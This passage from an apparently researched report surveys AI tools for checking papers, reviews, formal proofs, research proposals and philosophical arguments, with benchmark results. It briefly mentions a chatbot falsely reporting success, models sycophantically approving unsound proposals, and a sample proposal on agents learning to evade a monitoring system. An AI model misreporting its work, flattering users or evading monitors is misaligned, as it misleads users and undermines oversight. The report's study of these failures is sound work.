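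*FLAWS* (2025) cites controlled studies in which human experts also missed major errors and recommended flawed papers for acceptance. A tool that misses 40% of errors can still help, as long as authors and reviewers don't check less carefully when it finds nothing.

A paper can describe an experiment clearly and consistently but report numbers that nobody else can reproduce. Reading the text won't reveal this, so *PaperDoctor* (2026), a newer system for checking unfinished papers, reruns some of the experiments. It chooses them based on how important the claim is and how much computing the rerun needs.

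### When AI comments on the reviewers

*Human-AI Collaboration in Science at Scale* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 randomised trial involving 31,020 preprints. The researchers emailed AI-written feedback on about half of the preprints to their authors, which raised the number of revised versions over the next month by 12.55%. Few authors revise in any given month, so the increase came to about one extra revision for every 200 papers. Some of the effect may have come from being reminded of the paper, since the other authors received no email. The trial also did not establish that the revised papers contained fewer errors.

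The organisers of ICLR 2025, another machine learning conference, tried giving reviewers AI feedback on their reviews. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of five linked language models that looked for vague criticisms, questions the paper already answered, and unprofessional remarks. It did not suggest new criticisms. About an hour after a reviewer submitted a review, the system posted private comments on it, which the reviewer could ignore.

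The researchers randomly chose about half of the 44,831 reviews for feedback, and 18,946 of those received comments. Most of the other chosen reviews needed none. Of the reviewers who got comments, 26.6% revised their reviews, compared with 9.4% in the control group. Even if nobody else in the chosen group had revised, the rate for the whole group would have been 22%, so the feedback clearly caused many reviewers to revise. The researchers used a language model to compare the old and new versions, and estimated that reviewers had adopted 12,222 suggestions, nearly 18% of those the system made.

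It is harder to say whether the reviews got better. Two AI researchers compared 100 reviews with their revised versions, without knowing which was which, and preferred the revision 89% of the time. But Thakkar and colleagues drew these 100 from reviews whose writers had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions. The researchers also judged the reviews on how clear, specific and useful they were, and a review can become clearer while its criticism remains mistaken.

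Two of the published examples show that a reviewer's adoption of the AI's feedback can mean little. One reviewer asked how a method performed on Llama, Meta's language model. The AI pointed out that the paper seemed to report this already, so the reviewer asked for results on a newer version of Llama instead. Another reviewer complained that a paper covered too few visual tasks. The AI suggested two sample questions for the authors, and the reviewer pasted them into the review word for word. This may have made the second review more useful to the authors, but the reviewer had let the AI write a criticism instead of using it to test one.

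The feedback also led to slightly longer discussions between authors and reviewers. It had no significant effect on acceptance: the conference accepted 32.3% of papers with at least one review chosen for feedback and 30.8% of papers with none. Zou and Thakkar, in *Leveraging LLM feedback to enhance review quality*, say this fits the system's purpose of improving the discussion without arguing for or against any paper. That is reasonable, but it remains unknown whether the conference chose better papers as a result, and even a large change in the acceptance rate would not have shown that.

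### Reviews written by AI

In 2025, AAAI, a large conference covering all of artificial intelligence, went further and gave each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review one clearly labelled AI-written review in addition to the human ones (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). The AI gave no scores and made no recommendation on acceptance. Together, the AI reviews took less than a day to produce, and each cost under a dollar.

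In a survey with 5,834 responses, authors and committee members rated both kinds of review on nine criteria, using a five-point scale. AI reviews did better on six. Their biggest lead, an average of 0.67 points, was in identifying technical errors. But respondents thought AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues, contain technical errors of their own and make unhelpful suggestions. In written comments, the most common complaint was that the AI judged a paper's novelty and importance poorly.

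This comparison probably favors the AI. Authors provided 65% of the ratings of human reviews but 29% of the ratings of AI reviews, and people may rate criticism of their own work more harshly than criticism of someone else's. Everyone also knew which reviews came from the AI, which may have raised or lowered their ratings.

Biswas and colleagues also ran a test that didn't depend on opinion surveys. They had a language model plant 783 faults in published papers, and another model judged whether the AI review had found each one. The full system found 64%, compared with 43% for a single request. It did best on errors of correctness, at 76%, and worst on faults in how papers presented their significance, at 45%. The part of the system that looked specifically at significance had found 53% of those faults, but the system dropped some of them when it combined its findings into a final review.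 PAT also ends by merging several reports, so it could lose valid objections in the same way.

Many committee members thought that AI and human reviewers noticed different things. Almost half said the AI had raised a concern that a human would have struggled to catch, and about as many said it had missed something a human would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper.

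PAT doesn't rate papers, so it avoids judging their novelty and importance. But Jayaram and colleagues warn that tools like theirs could make reviewing harder, because authors who fix the obvious mistakes in a weak paper also remove signs that it is weak. Reviewers would still have the paper's results to help them judge its value, whereas someone who asks a model whether a research idea is worth trying has no results yet.

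### Proofs that a computer can check

Every checker described so far can approve a bad proof, but mathematics has a stricter method. In a proof assistant such as Lean, mathematicians write definitions, theorems and proofs in a programming language, and a program checks whether each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem* explains why mathematicians have rarely used this method for large results. A Lean proof must spell out every step, including the obvious ones that proofs for human readers skip. Proofs also build on centuries of earlier work, much of which is not yet in Lean.

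AI agents can now do much of that rewriting. On 26 October 2026 the company Axiom Math published a Lean version of the classification of finite simple groups, whose proof is often called the longest in mathematics. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the 24 ways of rotating a cube so that it looks the same. Finite simple groups are the units from which all finite groups are built, and the classification lists them all. The original proof takes up about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), its staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

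The work exposed mistakes in the published articles, most of them minor, such as misprints, wrong table entries and conditions an author forgot to state. Axiom also lists 34 notable places where the Lean proof had to depart from the published one. The most serious problem concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Huxiu's *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, traces it to a false claim in John Walter's 1986 proof, to which one particular group is a counterexample. Axiom worked with two experts on the classification, Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, to prove a new theorem that closed the gap. Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, describe this as an alternative route to the same result.

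The classification was therefore true all along, but part of the argument for it was unsound. Experts had relied on it for decades. They had also announced its completion too early, in 1983. One known gap was not filled until 2004, and filling it took another 1,221 pages.

Lean can expose such gaps because a separate program decides whether each step is valid, and persuasive writing has no effect on it. An AI agent that writes a false step can't simply report success, as ChatGPT did to Brooks. The mathematicians don't have to trust the agents or follow all 43 million lines.

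Somebody who knows the subject must still read the definitions and the final theorem to confirm that they mean what mathematicians intended, because Lean would accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. For example, the definition of a simple group might accidentally leave some groups out. This check is much less work than checking 15,000 pages.

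## SoundnessBench and TASTE: judging which research ideas are worth pursuing

A proof assistant can check a proof only after somebody has written one. Researchers have to decide what to work on much earlier, when they have a question and a plan but no results. A bad choice can waste months of work and a lot of computing time.

*SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can spot methodologically unsound plans at this stage, meaning plans whose experiments can't properly test the hypothesis. Suppose a team claims that its training method makes models better at arithmetic, but plans to measure only how fast they answer. The plan is unsound because no result could support the claim. An unsound plan is rarely worth carrying out as it stands, but soundness is only part of an idea's value, since a sound plan may address a question nobody cares about.

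### Turning papers back into proposals

Ho and colleagues needed many plans whose quality had already been judged, so they started with 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR between 2022 and 2026. ICLR's reviewers score a paper's soundness separately from its overall merit. The researchers kept papers whose reviewers were fairly confident and largely agreed. They labelled a paper strong if its average soundness score was 3 or more and weak if it was 2 or less, and dropped the rest.

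Next, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro reduce each paper to a proposal. It copied the hypothesis, planned experiments, related work and risks in nearly the original words, and left out the results. To catch mistakes, another model split each hypothesis and plan into single claims and looked for a passage in the paper to support each one. The researchers discarded any proposal with fewer than 70% of its claims supported. This left 1,099 proposals, 641 strong and 458 weak.

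The labels may be biased because the reviewers had read the whole paper, and a good result could have made them think better of the method. Ho and colleagues therefore recruited 12 machine learning researchers to judge 327 of the proposals from the hypothesis and planned experiments alone, with one researcher per proposal.

### Most models approved most weak proposals

Twelve models then judged every proposal, writing a justification before giving a verdict. With a neutral prompt, which asked for a structured assessment, they approved an average of 91.8% of the strong proposals and 74.0% of the weak ones. Meta's Llama 3.3 had the highest approval rate for weak proposals, at 98.0%.

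The models could recognize clearly bad methods. In a separate test, the researchers altered 100 strong proposals so that the experiments no longer matched the hypothesis at all. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 approved 77% of the originals but only 1% of the altered versions. Its failures were mostly on subtler faults, which researchers are also likely to miss and need help with.

Sycophancy may explain some of this approval, but it can't easily explain all of it. Ho and colleagues compared two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.5, one before and one after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and found that they behaved similarly. If the approval came mainly from training to please people, the raw version should have approved far fewer proposals. Using a larger model didn't solve the problem either. Between a Qwen3.5 model with 2 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts)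 and one with 35 billion, approval of strong proposals rose from 71.8% to 92.8%, but approval of weak ones also rose, from 69.0% to 80.8%.

Another possible explanation is that the models missed the faults because they didn't know the field well enough. The researchers tried ScholarEval, which searches the scientific literature before scoring an idea. It scored nearly every proposal above 7. Approving only proposals that scored at least 8 still let through 65.7% of the weak ones, and also rejected more than a quarter of the strong ones.

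### What happens when the model is told to be harsh

People who know that chatbots flatter often tell them to be brutal. Ho and colleagues tested a version of this by telling the models to call a proposal weak unless the idea and the experiments were clearly strong. Approval of weak proposals fell from 74.0% to 19.9%, but approval of strong proposals fell by about as much, from 91.8% to 36.2%.

To see why, imagine that a judge scores each proposal out of 100 and approves everything above a threshold of 50. The judge's discrimination is how reliably it scores sound proposals higher than unsound ones. If told to be stricter, the judge may raise its threshold to 80 without changing any scores. It will then approve fewer unsound proposals, but also fewer sound ones, and its discrimination will not improve.

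Balanced accuracy gives a rough idea of whether changing the prompt helped. It is the average of the share of strong proposals that a judge approves and the share of weak ones that it rejects. A judge that flips a coin, approves everything or rejects everything gets 50%. The 12 models averaged 58.9% with the neutral prompt and about 58.2% with the harsh one. The harsh prompt made them much less likely to approve proposals, but it didn't make their verdicts more accurate overall.

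That average conceals large differences between models, as these examples show.

| Model | Neutral: weak approved | Neutral: strong approved | Harsh: weak approved | Harsh: strong approved | Balanced accuracy, neutral to harsh |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.8% | 97.2% | 27.8% | 66.4% | 62.7% to 69.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.3% | 98.1% | 23.6% | 60.4% | 58.9% to 68.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.8% | 94.8% | 5.6% | 18.8% | 66.0% to 56.6% |
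| GPT-5.4 | 35.4% | 74.6% | 0% | 0% | 69.6% to 50.0% |
| Average of all 12 | 74.0% | 91.8% | 19.9% | 36.2% | 58.9% to 58.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro did better with the harsh prompt. GPT-5.4 was the most accurate model with the neutral prompt, but it rejected all 1,099 proposals with the harsh one.

Opus 4.6 may not have become any better at telling good proposals from bad. A judge that approves nearly everything makes little use of the differences it detects, so a threshold nearer the middle can improve its verdicts without changing its scores. GPT-5.4 presumably could still tell some good proposals from bad when it was rejecting them all, but its verdicts no longer reflected this. The best prompt therefore depends on the model, and users can't tell whether a prompt has improved the model's verdicts or made them much worse unless they try it on ideas of known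 quality.

### What approval is worth

Suppose a research group has 100 ideas, of which 30 are sound, and asks a model with the average approval rates about each one.

With the neutral prompt, the model approves about 28 of the 30 sound ideas and 52 of the 70 unsound ones, so about 35% of the ideas it approves are sound. The group already knew that any given idea had a 30% chance of being sound, so it learns very little from the model's approval. It learns more from a rejection, because only two or three of the roughly 21 rejected ideas, or about 12%, are sound.

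With the harsh prompt, the model approves about 11 sound ideas and 14 unsound ones out of 100, so an approved idea has a 44% chance of being sound. It rejects the other 75, and 19 of those are sound. Rejection therefore lowers an idea's chance of being sound only from 30% to about 25%, and a group that followed the model's judgments would discard most of its sound ideas.

| Prompt | Sound ideas approved (of 30) | Unsound ideas approved (of 70) | Chance that an approved idea is sound | Chance that a rejected idea is sound |
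|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28 | 52 | 35% | 12% |
| Harsh | 11 | 14 | 44% | 25% |

In both cases the rarer verdict is more informative, so someone should worry much more if their idea fails the neutral prompt than if it fails the harsh one. The better prompt also depends on the consequences of each kind of mistake. If the group can test an idea in an afternoon, trying 52 bad ones is manageable. If each test takes a year, it may prefer to lose some good ideas than spend years on bad ones.

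A group that picked its model carefully would do better than this. Approval from Opus 4.6 with the harsh prompt, or from GPT-5.4 with the neutral one, would raise the chance that an idea is sound from 30% to around 50%. That is a useful improvement, but about half of the approved ideas would still be unsound.

### Whether the labels are right

All of these figures depend on the reviewers' scores. When Ho and colleagues instead used the 12 experts' labels for 327 proposals, the models still approved 64.8% of those the experts called unsound. By the reviewers' labels, they approved 65.3% of the weak proposals in the same set, so the drop from 74.0% comes from the choice of proposals. The models' high approval rate for weak proposals therefore isn't an artefact of reviewers having seen the results.

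Based on the published percentages, the experts and the reviewers agreed on about 260 of the 327 proposals. When they disagreed, the experts were usually harsher. They rejected about 50 proposals that the reviewers had scored highly and accepted only about 17 that the reviewers had scored low. Some plans probably look sounder once people know they worked. The experts called only about a quarter of the proposals sound, so assuming that 30 in 100 ideas are sound is not too pessimistic.

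These counts allow a rough comparison between the models and the experts. Scoring the experts against the reviewers' labels, as the researchers scored the models, gives them a balanced accuracy of about 75%. The best model on those proposals, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the neutral prompt, reached about 69%, and the average was 59%. By this measure, the best model came fairly close to a single expert, but the typical model did not. Ho and colleagues did not design the study to measure human performance, and they warn that the experts' labels don't establish a human ceiling.

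The models could also have seen the original papers in training, since ICLR publishes its submissions. This doesn't seem to have mattered much, because models whose training data predates the 2026 papers approved 77.5% of that year's weak proposals, close to the rate for the whole set. A more serious limit is that every proposal came from finished machine learning work that somebody thought good enough to submit. SoundnessBench contains none of the half-formed ideas that people also show chatbots.

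### Choosing the better of two proposals

A model that approves nearly everything can still be useful if it can pick the better of two ideas when approving both isn't an option. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) uses this format to test whether models' choices match experienced researchers' preferences in AI safety, the study of how to prevent harm from AI systems. It compares proposals on overall merit, including whether the question matters, which is closer to value than soundness is.

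Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write the proposals. They started with 93 real ones by professional researchers, had the model infer what question might have prompted each, and had it write new proposals to answer such questions. Several rounds of selection left 135, three for each of 45 questions. One proposal is to test whether an AI agent gets better at evading a monitoring system after working inside it. The agent might notice, for example, that some of its actions take longer to go through. The test compares agents that have read only the system's rules with agents that have also seen records of their own earlier sessions.

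Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 (a typical idea from a language model) to 5 (an idea worthy of an experienced full-time researcher). Four of them scored each set of three proposals, first alone and then again after discussing their disagreements in pairs. Baig and colleagues checked each person's preferences against those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not joined that person's discussion.

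| Preferences between answers to the same question | Agreement with the other pair |
|---|---|
| All, before discussion | 53% |
| All, after discussion | 49% |
| "Strong" confidence, before discussion | 59% |
| "Strong" confidence, after discussion | 68% |
| "Strong" confidence, after discussion, scores at least two points apart | 83% |

At first the researchers agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance. Discussion didn't raise agreement overall. Agreement did rise when people said they were strongly confident, but that result is based on only 18 preferences. Recordings of the discussions show why people disagreed. In 17% of cases one person had misread the proposal, which discussion can fix. More often, people had different expectations about what would work (23%) or weighed importance, novelty and feasibility differently (21%). Discussion may not settle those disagreements,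 which can arise without either person making a mistake.

For the benchmark, the researchers kept only pairs of proposals that one person had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence after discussion. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, many of which combined answers to different questions. The researchers estimate that another experienced researcher would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time.

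Of the 19 models tested, Claude Fable 5 scored highest with 60%, followed by Kimi K3 with 59% and Grok 4.5 with 58%. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest with 41%. With so few pairs, a model that guesses could easily score anywhere between 40% and 60%, so the ranking is weak evidence of which models are better. Even Fable 5's score could be luck, because if all 19 models guessed independently, there would be about an even chance that at least one reached 60%. The gap between the models and the human estimate is harder to explain by chance.

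Some models changed their estimate of which proposal was better by up to 25 percentage points when the researchers swapped the order of the two proposals. The researchers averaged over both orders to cancel out this effect. Someone who asks a chatbot to compare two ideas can at least ask twice, once in each order.

The models also gave too much weight to how well a proposal answered the question. They had the same instructions as the human raters to ignore this, because every proposal answered its question well enough. But the models' explanations still relied on the question in 42% of comparisons between two proposals that answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on these pairs rose by 17 points. On pairs that answered different questions, Fable 5 reached 69% accuracy, not far below the human estimate. A user who describes a problem and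 asks a model which of two plans solves it better may get the plan that follows the description more closely, even if the other is the better idea.

### Objections to TASTE

The most basic objection is that the right answers are only the opinions of a few people, one of whom supplied 38 of the 92. Baig and colleagues reply that there is no better standard for questions like these, which is why they looked for cases where people agree. Their data also suggest that bad labels don't account for most of the models' errors. Fable 5 was right 64% of the time on the 63 pairs where most of the other researchers' scores favored the chosen answer, only a little better than its 56% on the 16 pairs where most favored the other one.

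Using proposals written by a model could have made the test harder for models in particular. Opus 4.6 wrote 80 proposals for each question, then graded them and discarded most. It had rated all the proposals it kept highly, so it may have trouble seeing the differences between them. This could partly explain why it scored only 45%. The researchers selected proposals this way to get high-quality ones, and they acknowledge that it made the set less original.

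When the researchers presented their results on an online forum, one reader said the comparison seemed unfair because the people had discussed their judgements and the models had not. People had agreed more often than chance only after discussion. The researchers replied that a capable model should gain more from extra time to reason than from a staged conversation, but conceded that it would be more accurate to say that models did worse than pairs of researchers who had discussed their judgements.

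Another reader thought that neither the raters nor the models had been given enough to work with. The raters spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and the models wrote fairly short answers without searching the web. Fable 5's score rose from 48% at its lowest reasoning setting to 60% at its highest, but most other models did not improve in the same way. Nobody has tested whether a model that could spend an hour reading earlier work would close the gap.

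Results also depended on the prompt. In the main test, models predicted a particular researcher's preferences. When Baig and colleagues asked for the model's own opinion instead, Claude Opus 5's score rose from 51% to 62%, while Fable 5's stayed at 60%. Kimi K3 reached 66% after seeing examples of the researchers' past ratings. Baig and colleagues suspect that models use such examples to learn which techniques each rater likes, which would raise their scores without improving their judgement of research.

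Newer models did not do clearly better than older ones, and progress on general tests of AI agents has not brought an obvious gain in this kind of judgement. Claude Opus 5 and one of OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models were among the strongest on those general tests, but in the main test Opus 5 scored 51% and the GPT-5.6 models scored 48% each. Claude Haiku 4.5, which came out nine months earlier, scored 56%. A score a little below 50% may just be bad luck on a test this small, but a model can also do worse than chance by consistently preferring something the raters disregarded, such as a close fit to the question.

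### Using results in place of opinions

Researchers can avoid relying on raters' opinions by waiting to see what becomes of an idea. In *TastyBench*, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) did this by counting citations by later papers. They took 38 papers from early 2024 about training language models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. For each paper, they fitted a straight line to the running total of citations over its first 15 months. The line's slope is the paper's citation velocity, the number of citations it gained per month.

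They then gave models pairs of short descriptions of papers' ideas, without results, and asked which project to pursue. They built a ranking from many of these choices and compared it with the ranking by citation velocity. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did badly, even when the prompt said that only citations mattered.

This result may reflect how papers gain citations more than how well the models judge ideas. A paper can be cited often because its authors are famous or had enough computing power for an impressive experiment, and a short description of the idea reveals neither. *TastyBench* also covers only published papers with at least 20 citations, so it doesn't test whether a model would recognise an idea that fails. Nobody measured how well people do at the same task. Mahajan and colleagues conclude only that the models lacked superhuman taste, and decline to say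 that they were worse than people.

*TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tests this judgement more directly, by running the experiments that models choose. It gave models eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model decided which experiment to run, a separate AI programmer carried it out, and the model used the result to plan the next one. Sherburn compared 20 models with 24 human experts by how much computing they needed to reach a given score. Claude Opus 5.5 matched the best expert attempts with less than half the computing, at about a thirtieth of the average cost of a human run. The uncertainty is large, and the true computing advantage could be anywhere from 1.15 to 4.37 times.

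TASTE did not include Opus 5.5, so the newer model may explain part of the contrast. The tasks also differ. Sherburn supplied the problems, so the models never had to decide what was worth studying. They could also change direction after a disappointing result, while a model reading a proposal has to predict that result. Someone with an untested idea may therefore learn more by asking a model for a small experiment that could prove the idea wrong, and running it, than by asking for its opinion of the plan.

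## The Conceptual Reasoning Index: judging arguments that have no agreed answer

A small experiment can show whether a research idea works, but no experiment can settle a conceptual question, such as whether it is fair to make motorists pay for other people's bus rides. Researchers therefore have no agreed answer to score a model against.

Cooper and colleagues get around the lack of agreed answers by scoring how well models judge individual arguments, which they think people can assess with less dispute than conclusions. Their dataset, LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), contains "position texts" and critiques of them. The positions come from books, blogs, online forums, students' philosophy coursework and other sources, and cover subjects such as ethics, politics, AI safety and the philosophy of mind. An expert rates each critique, usually taking 5 to 15 minutes for a short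 one. A model then rates the same critique, and the researchers compare the two ratings.

### What the experts rate

Each critique gets seven ratings between 0 and 1.

| Dimension | What the rater asks |
|---|---|
| Centrality | If the claims under attack were false, how much of the position would collapse? |
| Strength | How far does the critique refute those claims? |
| Correctness | What share of the critique is true? |
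| Clarity | Can a careful reader work out exactly what it means? |
| Dead weight | How much of it adds nothing to the argument? (Here 0 is best.) |
| Single issue | Does it keep to one point? |
| Overall | How good is it, all things considered? |

Centrality and strength matter most, and multiplying them gives an estimate of how much of the position the critique refutes. Suppose the councillor says her scheme could cut traffic in two independent ways, by attracting drivers to the buses or by deterring them with the parking charge, and gives each a 50% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 75%. An objection that completely refutes the first lowers that to 50%, a fall of one third. Its strength is 1, because it refutes everything it attacks, but its centrality is only about 0.33, so the product is also about 0.33. Raters start from this product and adjust the overall rating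 for things like insight, clarity and errors.

Several of the rules deal with objections that sound better than they are. A critique gets no strength for reporting that most philosophers reject a view. It also gets none for saying that a policy might have downsides without naming any, since whoever proposed the policy already knew that. A complaint that the text ignores the "nuanced complexities" of an issue counts as dead weight unless the critic says which ones. Adding a bad point to a good critique lowers its correctness but usually not its strength. That seems right for someone testing an idea, because one sound objection can be reason enough to reject a plan even if it comes with several bad ones.

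### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One position text concerns the "is/ought gap", the view that statements about how things are can never establish by themselves what anyone ought to do. The text claims to bridge the gap with an argument about characters from P. G. Wodehouse's comic novels:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

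The conclusion follows from the premises. Both premises look like plain statements of fact, one about what a woman believes and the other about how accurate her beliefs are.

One critique objects that premise 1 already contains an "ought". Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 labelled this critique excellent and rated it 0.9 overall, while three experts rated it 0, 0 and 0.05.

It fails because premise 1 only reports a belief. Someone who thinks nobody has any moral obligations could accept the premise, just as an atheist can accept that the Pope believes in God. The premise contains the word "ought", but it doesn't assert that Bertie ought to do anything.

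A better critique, which the experts rated between 0.95 and 1, finds the moral claim in premise 2. If everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true, then whenever she believes that someone ought to do something, they ought to do it. Premise 2 is therefore a sweeping moral claim, even though it doesn't contain the word "ought". If she is wrong about what Bertie ought to do, premise 2 is false, but premise 1 is still true because she still has that belief.

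Both critiques conclude that the argument doesn't bridge the gap, and the experts gave both a centrality of 1. The first critique's only error is the reason it gives. If the researchers had asked models only whether the argument works, Opus 4 would have answered correctly.

Opus 4 nearly identified the problem. Its reasoning noted that premise 1 describes a belief, but still concluded that the premise "smuggles in normative content". It covered all seven dimensions under separate headings without properly examining the step on which the critique depended. Cooper and colleagues describe this as a fairly typical failure, in which the model reaches a wrong conclusion without much thought. They could prevent only some of these failures by including examples in the prompt.

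They also tried the "thinking" modes that let a model reason at length before answering, and found that these rarely improved on ordinary step-by-step reasoning. They guess that developers had trained the longer reasoning mainly on mathematics and code, and that it didn't carry over. Some reasoning does seem to help newer models. In a small test in *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, Claude Opus 4.8 made fewer mistakes ranking critiques when it wrote out its reasoning than when it rated them immediately.

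### The three parts of the index

In August 2026 Cooper and colleagues combined LMCA with two other tests to make the Conceptual Reasoning Index. By then LMCA had grown to 1,461 rated arguments against 560 positions.

| Part | What the index uses | Weight | Estimated ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMCA | 1,461 rated arguments | 60% | About 85 |
| ACCoRD | 567 consistency constraints | 20% | 100 |
| DTBench | 407 questions on decision theory | 20% | About 100 |

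ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains) puts related questions to separate copies of a model and checks whether the answers are consistent. For example, the probability that two claims are both true can't be higher than the probability that the first is true. A model breaks this rule if it gives a 30% chance that a city will abolish bus fares and, in another conversation, a 40% chance that the city will both abolish fares and see traffic fall. Other constraints apply to how a model ranks its preferences. The full dataset has close to 14,000 constraints, all written by models, but the index uses only those that the researchers checked.

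DTBench is about decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. Its questions involve agents whose choices are evidence of what others will do or have predicted. In Newcomb's problem, the best-known case, you can take either a closed box alone or both that box and a second one, which visibly contains a thousand dollars. A very reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box if she expected you to take only that box, and nothing if she expected you to take both. Philosophers disagree about which choice is right. According to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, DTBench has 130 questions about attitudes to such disputes, which don't count towards the score. The 407 that do count have objectively correct answers, and guessing would get 40% of them right.

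Guessing scores 0 on the index as a whole. As of 10 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, with a margin of error of 2.1 points. A perfect judge would probably not reach 100, because the experts' ratings contain noise. Cooper and colleagues estimate that it would score about 85 on LMCA, which puts the ceiling for the index at around 91 (60% of 85, plus 40% of 100).

Scores have risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024. Claude Fable 5 answered 98% of DTBench's questions correctly, so the remaining room for improvement is mostly in judging arguments and staying consistent. Extrapolating the trend, Cooper and colleagues loosely estimate that LMCA will start to saturate around August 2027, but they are very unsure when ACCoRD will.

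Epoch AI explains that the LMCA score is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts', multiplied by 100, so a score of 73.6 doesn't mean that the model is right about 73.6% of arguments. Correlation measures whether two sets of ratings rise and fall together, regardless of how generous they are. A model that rated every critique 0.2 higher than the experts did would get a perfect score. A model could therefore do very well on LMCA and still tell a user that a worthless objection is serious.

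The index is also weak evidence of how well a model judges whole projects. Opus 5 has the highest score on the index, but it did little better than chance at choosing between research proposals in TASTE.

### Relying on one person's ratings

Emery Cooper, the first author, rated all but 16 of the 1,461 arguments, and she is the only rater for many of them. A sceptic could say that LMCA measures how closely a model agrees with her.

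The best evidence against this comes from an earlier version of the dataset, which had 951 critiques. Three colleagues each rated more than 100 of the critiques she had rated. The researchers measured the distance between two people's ratings as a weighted average of the differences on the 0-to-1 scale, and did the same for GPT-5, then the best model.

| Colleague | Critiques in common | Colleague's distance from Emery Cooper | GPT-5's distance from Emery Cooper |
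|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

All three experts' ratings were closer to hers than GPT-5's were, so her ratings reflect something other experts also see. But the gap isn't large, and Kastner's margin of error overlaps with GPT-5's. Because models have improved since then, much of the remaining difference between the best model and a human colleague may be hard to distinguish from noise in her ratings.

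In a separate test, four people rated the same 52 critiques and two others rated some of them. They then spent seven or eight hours discussing their disagreements, with instructions not to change their minds merely because others disagreed. Before the discussion, each person's ratings differed from the group's final average by a mean of between 0.081 and 0.127. Afterwards, each person's mean difference was below 0.07, while GPT-5's was 0.169. The human differences are slightly understated because the group average includes each person's own ratings.

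The discussions also somewhat support scoring arguments instead of conclusions. In one case, raters who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was correct still largely agreed on how strong the critique was. Most of the large disagreements arose because raters read a text differently or expected different amounts of detail, and discussion reduced nearly all of them to 0.3 or less.

Three disagreements between raters stayed large. One concerned a position text claiming that poverty doesn't make people less free, because only interference by others can do that. The critique compares someone born without legs with someone whose government removed their legs at birth, and argues that it would be odd to call the first free to walk and the second unfree. Emery Cooper rated the critique 0.35 overall, while three colleagues gave it 0.70, 0.70 and 0.78. How strong it seems depends on whether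 the reader shares this intuition, and the rubric can't settle that. If Cooper had been the only rater, a model that agreed with the other three would have lost marks.

So her ratings are a reasonable standard for judging whether an objection misses the point, but a poorer one for judging objections that appeal to intuition. Her colleagues worked on the same project and used the same rubric, and Cooper and colleagues accept that other raters might have disagreed more about intuitions.

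Models may also be able to score well partly by recognising the researchers' style rather than by judging the argument. The long critiques that the researchers wrote are almost always strong, while those written by models are disproportionately weak. Raters could often tell who had written a critique, even though they weren't shown the author. The fine-tuned judge described earlier kept its advantage when the researchers reworded the critiques, so recognising style is less likely to be the main explanation for that advantage.

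### Arguments rated by larger numbers of people

Other researchers have used judgments from many ordinary people instead of a few experts. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (Ocampo, Nyiranziza and Ceolin, 2026) used 1,271 arguments on 20 debate topics. Online workers had compared the arguments in 13,952 pairs, choosing which had better logic, which was more persuasive, and which did more to help resolve the disagreement. The study gave twelve open models the same choices, with ties allowed.

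The best model, a 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, agreed with the workers 53% of the time. Guessing would have scored 36%, and always giving the workers' most common answer would have scored 47%.

Ocampo and colleagues also turned the choices into rankings with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each argument a strength γ such that the chance of people preferring argument *i* to argument *j* is γᵢ / (γᵢ + γⱼ). If one argument has a strength of 3 and another 1, people should prefer the first 75% of the time. The correlation between Llama's ranking and the workers' was between 0.33 and 0.48, depending on the measure. It is hard to know how bad that is because only one worker judged each pair, so there is no record of how often two workers would agree.

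Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues (2026) combined 46 tasks from 33 existing datasets in *ArgBench*. The tasks include finding the premises in a text, identifying fallacies and rating the quality of an argument. They concluded that judging quality was the hardest skill for the models. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 scored highest at it, with 0.477 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.560 for tasks about an argument's reasoning and 0.664 for tasks about its point of view. Larger models had less of an advantage over smaller ones in judging quality than in the other skills.

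These results look worse for AI than the index does, but neither study included the models that lead the index. The standards also differ. An online worker may prefer an argument for its style or its conclusion, so a model that fails to predict that preference hasn't necessarily misjudged the argument. LMCA tests whether a model agrees with someone who has spent several minutes working out whether an objection succeeds, which is closer to what a person testing an idea needs.

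### A consistent model and a model that notices inconsistency

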